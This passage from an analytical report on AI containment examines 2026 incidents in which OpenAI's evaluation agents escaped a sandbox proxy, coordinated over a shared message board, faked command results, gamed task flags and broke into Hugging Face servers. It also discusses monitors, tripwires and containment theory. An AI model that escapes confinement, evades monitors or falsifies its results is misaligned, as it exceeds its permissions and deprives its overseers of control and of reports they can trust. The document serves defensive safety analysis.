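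AISI left the connection open on purpose, so the mistake was in its judgement. The institute had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models became more capable. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary. Errors in some of the prompts also led agents to believe that they could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. Internet access had been the default for this kind of test, but AISI now requires staff to justify it for each evaluation. Other operators could go further and make every permission expire when the model changes, so that someone has to decide again whether to grant it.

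Haste makes such errors more likely. An engineer with a deadline may open the network for an afternoon to make a repair and forget to close it, and two approvers in a hurry may sign a request without reading it carefully. Software can close temporary openings automatically. Making an approver read carefully is harder, but the company can at least ask her to write down what she checked, which takes a few minutes and makes a careless approval easier to spot later.

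Some insiders would open the boundary deliberately, for money, out of resentment or on principle. In the discussion of Tuxedage's game, one commenter wrote that it would be immoral to lock up a human mind copied into a computer, or anything reasonably equivalent. The system wouldn't have to persuade an employee who already believed this about it. Yudkowsky's rules ban real-world bribes, but in a real case an AI with access to money, or an outsider who wants the system, could pay an employee to release it.

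Two-person release works against a disloyal employee, as it does against a persuaded one, because neither can approve a release alone. It fails if two people conspire, or if one administrator controls the software that enforces it and can approve a request in a colleague's name. That administrator's actions should therefore also require a second person's approval, and the record of them should go to a machine she can't alter. These precautions lower morale because they treat trustworthy people as suspects, but staff may accept them more readily if they also apply to the chief executive.

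Commercial pressure is the hardest cause to guard against, because it can lead a company to open the boundary with everyone's approval. If a customer is waiting and a competitor has already released a similar agent, the company's leaders may decide that the tests were good enough and order wider access. The system then gets out, though this doesn't count as an escape because the operators permitted it. The procedures for gatekeepers would not prevent this, because the people giving the order can also change them. The company can make such a decision harder by publishing its conditions for release before testing begins, and by giving a veto to someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the product. A veto held by an outside body would be stronger, because the company could not withdraw it when a deadline approached.

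## Testing the boundary, watching it and stopping a run

A company that publishes its release conditions before testing needs to know how much a test can establish. Suppose the company with the bug-fixing agent runs 300 repairs in its sandbox and sees no escape. If the runs are independent and the agent escapes in a fraction p of them, the chance of seeing no escape in 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. A higher rate would very probably have produced at least one escape, so the 95% upper limit on the escape rate is about 1%.

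At 100 repairs a day, an escape rate of 1% would mean about one escape a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 clean runs are too few to establish that. The upper limit on the rate is roughly three divided by the number of clean runs, so the company would need about 30,000 clean runs to lower it to one in 10,000. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a developer that launched 30,000 agents would still have a 95% chance of at least one escape.

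### When a clean record stops counting

The limit holds only for runs like those in the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in a hacking test, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. If 300 runs without an escape in that set-up put the limit at 1%, the same model could still escape in nearly every run without those instructions and software.

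The choice of tasks also affects how much misbehaviour a test reveals. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a flag. Before July 2026, 198 of them had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board during the attack on Hugging Face. Relative to their number, they came up about 47 times as often as the other tasks. A tester who had removed them as useless would probably have seen much less misbehaviour.

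A new model may exploit flaws that its predecessor could not, as happened on SandboxEscapeBench within five months. New tools give the agent new things to attack, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. After any such change, the count of clean runs should restart from zero. The old results are still a rough guide to the chance of escape, but they no longer set an upper limit on it.

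Runs that share a server aren't independent either. If one agent can leave a discovery where the others will find it, 300 runs are closer to one very long run. The company should isolate the runs from one another before counting them. It should also spend part of its budget on red-teaming, in which people or other agents attack the boundary on purpose. Red-teaming finds particular holes that the company can close, but it doesn't measure how often an agent escapes in ordinary use.

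### Layers that fail together

No practical test can establish an escape rate of one in a million, so operators try to reach that rate by combining layers of confinement. If three independent layers each fail once in 100 tries, all three fail together once in a million tries (100 × 100 × 100). At that rate, the expected number of escapes in 10,000 runs is 0.01.

Now suppose that a single cause defeats all three layers at once in one of every 1,000 runs. The escape rate rises to about one in 1,000, and the shared cause accounts for 99.9% of escapes. Halving the frequency of that cause would halve the escape rate, while making every layer ten times more reliable would hardly change it.

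Layers can share a cause of failure, such as a password that opens several of them or an administrator who can change them all. The same cause can disable the alarm along with the barrier. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes how agents got into the company's store of secrets and read 956 of them, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI now calls for overlapping and independent controls to prevent, detect and limit an attack.

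When an agent is searching for a way out, the figure of one failure in 100 tries is better read as the chance that a layer contains a flaw the agent can find. Unlike a worn switch, which may fail once and work the next time, a software flaw is there on every try, so once an agent has found it, the layer fails for that agent every time. Even then, the chances for different layers can be multiplied together only if breaking one layer doesn't help the agent break the next.

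### Alarms and the authority to act on them

A tripwire is a condition that should never arise in normal use and that stops the system if it does. An operator might leave a fake password where no task requires the agent to look, and stop any run that tries to use the password. An outbound-traffic alert instead flags unusual traffic leaving the boundary, such as a connection to an unfamiliar address or a very large upload.

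The traffic alert and the tripwire make different mistakes. Suppose there are 10,000 runs in a day, and the AI system tries to escape in ten of them. If the traffic alert catches nine of the attempts but also goes off in 1% of ordinary runs, it produces about 100 false alarms, and only about 8% of its alarms are real. If the tripwire catches only four attempts but goes off by mistake in one ordinary run in 100,000, about 98% of its alarms are real, so it can safely stop a run without waiting for a person. The operator needs both, because the tripwire misses six attempts and a person has to check each traffic alert before stopping a run.

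If each of the 109 daily traffic alerts takes half an hour to check, staff spend about 55 hours a day on them. Raising the alert threshold reduces that work but misses more escape attempts. Separate thresholds for different tasks can help, since a run that needs no network access should trigger an alert on its first connection.

An alert with an 8% chance of being real is worth stopping a run for if an escape would do more than about 12 times as much harm as the interruption. An operator can make the interruption less harmful by freezing the virtual machine instead of shutting it down, which keeps both the unfinished work and the evidence.

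Someone in security should decide whether to stop a run, without needing the consent of the team that wants the result, and someone with no stake in the result should approve the restart. The team knows the experiment best, so responders should ask for its explanation, but it also has a reason to find that explanation convincing. Letting security decide will cause some unnecessary stops, especially if the responder doesn't understand the work.

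### The warnings of May and June 2026

OpenAI's agents had been probing their boundary for at least two months before they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI hasn't published what would have been lost by stopping them at each point, but the kind of work under way gives a rough indication. The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could reach the package proxy, and some runs could also read web pages through a controlled cache.

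On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on the internet. It couldn't open them, so it tried to make the package proxy fetch them. The network barrier held, but the agent managed to write a file to the proxy, which showed that the separation between runs was weak. Stopping the run would have lost almost nothing, because the agent had no way to finish its task as intended. OpenAI doesn't mention an alarm in its account.

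Four days later, another agent left a note on the proxy asking other agents for a missing file. More agents soon found notes like this and added their own. At this stage they didn't need to exploit a flaw, because OpenAI had given them all the same credential.

By 26 May, agents had made the proxy connect to the internet for them, partly by using information from these notes. Both the network barrier and the separation between runs had failed. An internal OpenAI team noticed some of this activity at around the same time, so human observation worked, but the training continued. Stopping the training to rebuild the proxy would have delayed research models that OpenAI did not intend to release, perhaps by days or weeks.

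Training reinforces whatever earns a good score, so continuing with the hole open probably also made the model harder to confine. OpenAI later found that agents probed their infrastructure more and more often during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack.

### An alert, an outage and a restart

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights over the proxy. The next day, a monitoring tool reported that something was systematically scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to the evaluation and saw that its agents were using the proxy to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

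Detection had worked within about a day, but the decision not to stop the run was the weak point. Stopping would have meant losing one evaluation, which OpenAI could have repeated after repairing the proxy. On 29 June, agents began running their own commands inside the proxy. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice. The staff may have thought that a hacking test would inevitably look like hacking. That possibility is a good reason to agree before such a test on what would count as going too far.

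The evaluation continued until the agents' traffic crashed the proxy late on 4 July. A tripwire should have stopped it earlier. On 5 July, responders found an administrator account that nobody had authorised, took the proxy offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the proxy without the shared credential, which also erased the message board. The new proxy held at first, and three attempts to reach the internet through it failed on 6 July.

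OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. It had closed the holes it knew about, but the proxy was still a complicated program with an internet connection, and agents had just found a previously unknown flaw in it. The leaders of the response also didn't realise how significant the message board was, although responders had seen it on 27 June. Waiting would have delayed the test results. OpenAI blocked the agents' access to the proxy on 20 July, the same day it decided to, so the main drawback of blocking it earlier would have been losing the evaluations that needed the proxy.

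### From renewed access to the intrusion

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what happened next. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining messages and transcripts. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents after the restart. The earliest runs in their data began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and an agent reached the internet about three hours later.

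That evening, an agent with an impossible task started a new message board. Within three hours of its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The rebuilt proxy had failed to keep the runs apart, so one agent's discovery was again available to all the others.

On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. OpenAI's outbound controls kept one of them off the internet until it got around them through the proxy. The proxy also gave agents a way to communicate, so it was a shared cause of both failures. On the same day, agents took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running.

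The agents then looked for information about ExploitGym on Hugging Face. One of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and shared them on 10 July. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used the credentials and several software flaws to run commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and download four private code repositories. They went from a single server process to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

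About 700 agents took part. METR found that 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours beforehand, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. A few refused on ethical grounds.

As far as anyone has established, no OpenAI barrier stopped the intrusion. Many of the agents, including all 11 main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face's defences failed to keep the agents out, but its staff detected them and cut off the rest on 13 July. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not used them on these evaluations.

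Stopping the evaluation on 9 July or later would have lost very little, because the results were already spoiled. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks, so a correct flag no longer proved hacking skill. They kept going because they wrongly believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained each flag. According to METR, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. They were persisting at a task on a huge scale, which fits escape level 2.

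METR's investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication. To analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that it made mistakes and may have judged the agents too charitably. The count of 1,200 agents that used the board is probably more reliable than the count of 700 that joined the attack, because a simple text search could find the first group, while identifying the second required interpretation.

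METR also found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the results of some of their commands. All the fakes it noticed were small tests. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements can be true only if the graders and monitors use a different record from the transcripts METR received. Before relying on its monitors, an operator should find out which record they use and whether an agent can alter it.

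### Detection on 19 July

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI still didn't know that its own agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents had regained internet access. The alert was about a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. Between the alert and the response, agents read the 956 secrets and took control of the machine underneath the proxy. If responders had stopped the evaluation as soon as the alert arrived, OpenAI would have lost only five and a half hours of a run it abandoned that day anyway.

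OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, but stopping it completely still took days. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family, but it found another version running on 29 July. Whoever is responsible for stopping a run therefore needs an up-to-date list of what is running and where, as well as permission to end it.

### What OpenAI changed

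OpenAI removed the proxy from the research environment, required virtual machines for high-risk code and added network controls outside the sandbox, so breaking one layer should no longer be enough to reach the internet. It also planned new tripwires and a tool for stopping whole groups of evaluations at once.

OpenAI extended its reasoning monitors to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It says the current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from that incident, so they may do less well on a new kind of attack. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody acted on the alert on 27 June.

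The new rule for severe alerts addresses that problem. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The rule would almost certainly have led to a pause after the network scan of 27 June, because responders had confirmed that it was real. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, and it aims to eventually make shutdown automatic for severe problems.

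OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Stopping a single run in June would have been much less disruptive.

### The escape of 20 September

A real escape soon tested the new safeguards. An agent in training had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only stored web pages. Its search tool returned irrelevant results, and its attempts to contact other search engines failed. It then found a gap in the DNS filter and reached a public chatbot. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that the agent sent the chatbot at least 20 queries, including one asking for the capital of France.

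According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), the company's safety case (a written argument that the system was safe enough to run) had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. The network barrier failed, but the monitors flagged the breach in 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

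The automatic stop then failed. According to The Straits Times, a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but it took more than two hours for someone to stop the run by hand.

| Date of alert | What set it off | First response | When the activity stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A scan of the research network | Staff advised that the run need not stop | A week later, when the proxy crashed |
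| 5 July | The crashed proxy | Staff investigated | Later that day, when they took the proxy offline |
| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials | Staff investigated | Staff began stopping runs after five and a half hours |
| 20 September | Access to the public internet | A reviewer acknowledged it within three minutes | After more than two hours |

Detection had improved from days to minutes, and the agent apparently did little damage. But the reviewer seems to have assumed that the machine would stop the run. An alert should therefore stay open, even after someone acknowledges it, until someone has confirmed that the run has ended.

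Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were not enough. OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models, and decided not to resume training the model involved. The training score had correctly penalised the escape, so it would have been unwise to assume that more of the same training would solve the problem.

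### What the October tests add

OpenAI resumed this work on 1 October, after 11 days. It first used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries, according to *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October. The red-team agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, reached the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws they found.

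One flaw was in Brotli, a common data compression program. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. An operator who installed every available update would still have had the flaw.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. There could still be a hidden route that is difficult to exploit, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. The easy route is tolerable only if the mechanism for stopping a run works, and OpenAI says it has improved that mechanism since September.

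The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood, in a pilot review earlier in the year, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every such weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so Hugging Face was one of many targets.

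### A badly built sandbox or a new level of ability

Much of what happened supports the view that OpenAI built and ran its sandbox badly. It gave many agents the same credential for a shared server with an internet connection, did not use its best monitors on a dangerous evaluation, and let a run continue after seeing its agents scan the network. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* noted alleged weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring within days of the disclosure. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's announcement was public relations first and an apology second. By this account, calling the incident unprecedented presents ordinary carelessness as a technical achievement.

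The other view is that the agents had become too capable for precautions that used to be good enough. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it described the test environment as highly isolated and stressed that the models had combined several flaws to get out. The models also broke into Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI had not built. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts saw the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the level of hacking ability the company classes as Critical.

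The October tests support this second view, since agents still found ways out of an environment that OpenAI had spent months strengthening. But greater ability doesn't explain the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, when staff already had clear evidence of trouble and could have kept the evaluation stopped. An operator may not be able to find every flaw before its agents do, but it can rehearse stopping a run by raising a realistic alarm without warning and timing how long the agent keeps working.

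## How long a general intelligence can be held

OpenAI repaired the flaws that its red-team agents found in October, but a more capable model may find others. Williams and Yampolskiy think nobody can confine a level 3 system indefinitely. People defend that claim with a theorem about what programs can predict, an argument about simulated worlds, and the observation that small risks add up over the years. The theorem is the best known of the three but the least informative about how long a boundary will last.

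### A test that cannot exist

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. Any prediction about this program would be wrong, so the procedure cannot exist.

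Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes in D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. They call the machine containable if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that running R on D will harm humans, and otherwise lets it run. Such a strategy needs a test for harm, and their proof shows that no perfect test exists:

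1. Suppose a test always finishes and always tells correctly whether running a program on an input will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then does something that certainly harms humans.
4. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to do the harm. If T never stops, HaltHarm never gets that far.
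5. Apply the test to HaltHarm. If the test predicts harm, T stops on I, and if it predicts no harm, T runs forever.
6. The test has now solved the halting problem for any T and I, which Turing proved impossible. The test therefore cannot exist.

For example, T could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. HaltHarm would then be dangerous only if such a number exists. Mathematicians have been trying to settle whether one does since 1742. A perfect test for harm would settle it automatically by examining HaltHarm, without running it.

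### What the proof leaves open

To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program on any input and that at least one thing it can do harms humans. They conclude that no single algorithm solves every case of the containment problem. Intelligence plays no part in the proof. An office computer can also run any program that fits in its memory, and it could hurt someone if connected to the right machinery. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee and are confident for practical purposes that they are safe. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They may be right, but they also say that computability theory cannot answer the question.

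The theorem also allows a cautious test, such as one that rejects every program containing the harmful action, whether or not the program would ever reach it. This test always finishes and never approves a HaltHarm that does harm, but it also rejects the harmless ones, in which T runs forever. Alfonseca and colleagues write that, at best, people will have to live with a small but positive error rate. All of those errors could be safe programs that the test rejected. In practice, a real AI system's harmful actions aren't labelled, so a test cautious enough to catch them all might reject nearly everything useful.

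An operator can often confine a program without predicting what it will do. If HaltHarm does its harm by sending a command over a network, the operator can remove the network connection and let T run indefinitely, without knowing whether it will stop. But she does need a prediction when the harm would come from something she lets out on purpose, such as a piece of code or a recipe for a drug.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also objects that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about a particular one. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

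The busy beaver, which Alfonseca and colleagues gave as an example of a hard case, now illustrates both sides of this dispute. A busy beaver is a very simple machine with a fixed number of internal states that writes as many symbols as possible on a blank tape before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about 40 machines with five states were still unresolved because nobody could prove that they ran forever. In 2024, an online group of volunteers settled them all and confirmed that the five-state busy beaver is a machine discovered in 1989, which stops after 47,176,870 steps. So people can prove things about particular machines even when no general method exists, but this proof took 35 years for machines with only five states.

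CSER also suggests building an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This would rule out a coding agent, whose job is to run whatever code a repair requires. For such an agent, it makes more sense to prove properties of the boundary, as the seL4 proofs do, because they hold regardless of what runs inside. Nobody knows how to prove that a large neural network is harmless, or even how to define harm precisely enough to try.

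The theorem is about superintelligence, but Alfonseca has extended its conclusion to human-level AGI. According to Yuan (2021), he reasoned that such a system would be equivalent to a human being, and asked whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. This comparison doesn't come from the theorem, and it supports a weaker conclusion, since most prisoners don't escape even though prisons don't control them in all circumstances.

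### Watching a simulated world

Chalmers thought a leakproof simulated world would be pointless because people would have to watch the AI inside it to decide whether to give it access to our world, and what they saw would affect what they did.

The watchers can also give the AI more access, and they will have reason to, since many of the benefits they hope for depend on it. An AI that can talk to them can promise to cure diseases. Even without talking, an AI that has read human texts may work out how to behave so that they let it out. To prevent this, the designers would have to keep information about people out of the simulation, which they could never do completely, because they built it and its quirks may reveal something about them.

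Watching a system uses a permitted channel, so it doesn't breach confinement by itself. The argument therefore depends on the system persuading someone to open a boundary. AI systems already change people's opinions more than expert human persuaders do, but nobody has measured whether they could persuade a trained gatekeeper to do this. Chalmers was nearly certain that confinement would fail only for superintelligence. He thought the first human-level systems would be easier to confine, and he expected an initial period in which people could observe them without handing over control. Level 3 includes those systems, so his argument doesn't show that all confinement at level 3 must fail.

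Alfonseca and colleagues quote a harsher conclusion from Yampolskiy, who wrote in 2012 that people should never let an AI out of its box. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) extends the case from boxes to control of advanced AI in general. If no test can ever justify a release, the AI has to stay confined forever, so it matters whether a boundary can last that long. But the theorem doesn't rule out a proof or a cautious test that would justify releasing one particular system. An operator who has neither can delete the system instead of confining it forever.

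An AI system can be confined indefinitely if nobody uses it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* observes that sandboxing an AI is trivial because "you can just not run it". A system that is switched off cannot attack anything, and a system whose output nobody reads cannot persuade anyone, but neither is useful. The claim that indefinite confinement is impossible therefore has to be about systems that people run and benefit from. For those systems, it matters how much benefit people can get before confinement fails.

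### Risk that adds up over the years

Suppose a boundary that has held so far always has a 1% chance of failing in the next year. The chance that it holds for 100 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 years the chance is about one in 23,000, and it approaches zero over longer periods. This is the best argument that a confined system will eventually escape, because it doesn't require knowing how the system will get out.

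A boundary is certain to fail eventually only if its yearly risk doesn't fall too fast. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of holding forever is 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9975 and so on, or about 98%. As long as failure isn't certain in any one year, a boundary has some chance of lasting forever if its yearly risks add up to a finite total, which is 2% in this example. If the total grows without limit, the boundary will eventually fail.

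| Yearly risk of failure | Chance of holding 10 years | 100 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 90% | 37% | None |
| 1%, then half as much each year | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 97% | 95% | None |
| 1%, then twice as much each year | None | None | None |

A boundary that is certain to fail eventually may still last a very long time. If the risk of failure each year is 1% divided by the number of the year, the boundary has an even chance of lasting roughly 10³⁰ years, far longer than the universe has existed. The same point comes up with industrial accidents. In the Swiss cheese model, each layer of safety is a slice with moving holes, which one day line up however many slices there are. Williams and Yampolskiy cite the reply of Shrivastava and colleagues that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes", since the accident may not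 happen until long after the system is retired.

The yearly risk of escape can fall if the system stays the same while its boundary improves. An operator can freeze the model, erase what it learns between runs and repair each flaw she finds. A laboratory that keeps putting new models behind the same boundary should expect the risk to rise as the models become more capable. As an illustration, if the risk starts at 1% and doubles every year, the boundary has a 49% chance of holding for six years and no chance of holding for eight. The actual rate may differ, but ability can rise quickly, as it did on SandboxEscapeBench.

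The system's access may grow along with its ability. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic reports that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which Anthropic would have refused to do a year earlier. According to Anthropic, better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but the damage a failure could do keeps growing.

Even with a frozen model, some risk probably never goes away. Over a century, the laboratory may change owners or run out of money, and somebody may decide to open the boundary. If this risk were one in 10,000 a year, the boundary would have a 99% chance of lasting 100 years and an even chance of lasting about 6,900. Nobody has measured the yearly risk for a real boundary, and tests without an escape can only put an upper limit on it. Williams and Yampolskiy are probably right that no AI in regular use will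 stay confined forever, but a laboratory can't tell from that whether its boundary will hold for the ten days or ten years it needs.

### Getting some use from a confined AGI

The risk also depends on what people do with the system. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines the Oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. The paper finds that an Oracle may be safer than an unrestricted AI but is still potentially dangerous and difficult to control.

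Short runs give an AI less time to find a flaw. A comment on *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes the Trail of Bits tester's advice to limit how long agents can operate and to start each use in a pristine environment. The limit may have to be very short. When OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July, an agent reached the internet in about three hours. Short runs also rule out long projects, unless the operator passes notes from one run to the next, which restores the AI's memory. Chalmers mentioned slowing the simulation down instead, which gives the watchers more time to consider each action but also makes them wait longer for anything useful.

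Narrow questions leave little room for persuasion. Twenty questions with four possible answers each yield at most 40 bits, the equivalent of five characters of text. A doctor could use such answers to choose among treatments she already considers safe. But the number of bits doesn't limit the harm an answer can do. If the question is whether a program is safe to run outside the boundary, a single false "yes" can release a harmful program.

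Operators need to trust an AI less when they can check its answers. Suppose they ask for the two prime factors of a long number. An ordinary program multiplies the factors, puts the smaller one first, and discards anything incorrect. Only one answer can pass, so the AI can convey only one bit, by giving the answer or withholding it. If the program always reports at a fixed time, the AI can't signal through the timing of its answer either. Few useful questions have a single correct answer that a program can check. If a million different molecules would pass the same laboratory test, the AI's choice among them can convey about 20 bits, and the chosen molecule may have an effect that nobody tested for.

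An AI's answers can also be used to attack the program that reads them. *The AGI Containment Problem* warns that an AGI asked for images could hide messages in them or use them to attack the software that displays them. Text is also risky if another AI reads it. Green cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass self-replicating instructions from one system to the next, although he knows of no case outside tests.

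*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes removing the Oracle's reason to manipulate people. Suppose a machine secretly picks one answer in 100 at random, hides it from everyone, and later scores it against what actually happened. People see the other 99 answers, which don't count toward the Oracle's score. If the Oracle cares only about its score, it gains nothing by manipulating readers, because nobody reads the answers that count. Since it can't tell which answers those are, its best policy is to make every answer as accurate as it can.

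This design works only for questions that a machine can score later, such as next week's price of a share. Each answer predicts what will happen if nobody reads it, so it may be wrong once traders act on it. The Oracle must also have no goal except its score, and ensuring that is an alignment problem.

Babcock and colleagues mainly had in mind confining an AGI to test it before release. They point out that the tests needed to show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe. They also expect that an AGI that knows about a test will probably want to pass it, even if it lacks the property being tested for. A pass may be only one bit of output, but it leads to the AGI's release.

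The first AGI may also arrive before anyone thinks such tests are necessary. Babcock and colleagues imagine a system that learns to play *Super Mario Brothers* and whose only goal is a high score. It finds bugs in the game and uses them to set the score to 2,147,483,647, the highest number the game can store. It then finds that the software around the game can record higher scores, breaks into that software, and ends up running its own code on a server. Because developers who think they are training a game-player could be surprised in this way, Babcock and colleagues want the container to hold even if the AGI is much more intelligent than expected. They also want every run to be exactly repeatable, so that researchers can replay suspicious behaviour with more instruments attached.

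### Confinement and alignment

Many security specialists think ordinary good practice would have prevented the failures of 2026. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay from September, reports that they mostly blame companies for neglecting basic precautions. In TechRadar, Coder's chief executive argues that the Hugging Face attack would have turned out very differently with a properly configured sandbox. However, the October escapes from hardened virtual machines are evidence against this view.

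The post *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* goes much further and argues that developers could confine an arbitrarily powerful AI at almost no cost. They would remove clocks, network functions and every other source of unpredictable input, and filter the training data so that it revealed nothing dangerous. The only outside input left would be hardware errors, and the AI could learn nothing from them because they are purely random.

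The replies mostly dispute how much usefulness the plan would sacrifice and how hard it would be to carry out. To design a faster processor, the AI would have to know how existing factories work, which tools are available and what customers want. A competitor's AI that knew all this could do far more. Filtering every indirect clue out of a language model's training text would also be extremely hard. The plan also limits only what the AI learns, and a perfectly predictable program can still produce code that does damage when somebody runs it.

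Mickens, one of the designers of Guillotine, also favours better engineering but doesn't claim that it is cheap or finished. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), he calls for sandboxes that are harder to break out of, and recalls that as recently as 2025 some people dismissed such work as a defence against science fiction. He adds that a developer has good reason to keep its sandbox design secret, but that outsiders who could study the design might find the flaws before an agent did.

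Green says he is mostly trying to judge other people's arguments in his September essay. His account of the year includes evidence that the agents were skilled and that OpenAI was careless. The agents used stolen credentials to search Hugging Face's internal messages for information about their own evaluation. Green thinks the known incidents may be only a small part of the total, because outside investigators keep finding traces of agents on public websites.

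According to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view*, AI safety researchers mostly see the same incidents as a crisis for alignment, and expect the problem to get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning. Many of them think confinement supplements alignment by giving developers time and a place to test. The essay argues that known methods of control (measures outside the AI itself, such as sandboxes and monitoring) would have prevented the Hugging Face attack but won't hold future agents without much more investment. It predicts that extra effort on control will achieve more at present than extra effort on alignment.

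The escape rate is the rate of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed, so making attempts ten times rarer lowers it as much as making the boundary ten times more reliable. Both are worth working on, and it makes sense to begin with whichever is easier. For the agents of 2026, that is often the boundary, since removing a vulnerable proxy is easier than changing a model's goals.

Alignment matters more at level 3. Successful alignment would remove the drive to escape, so the system would no longer be at level 3, while a better boundary would leave it there. But a system that can defeat a strong boundary may also be able to fool the tests meant to show it is aligned, so both protections could fail together.

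Both protections also depend on whoever runs the system. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view* points out that neither alignment nor control helps against malicious users, so it also recommends strengthening the defences of likely targets. One LessWrong commenter expects that, as AI spreads, somebody less careful will eventually run a powerful system in a weak sandbox. Competition makes this more likely, because a system is more useful with current information about the world. Confining one laboratory's AGI for ten years would not protect anyone from a similar system that a competitor released after two.
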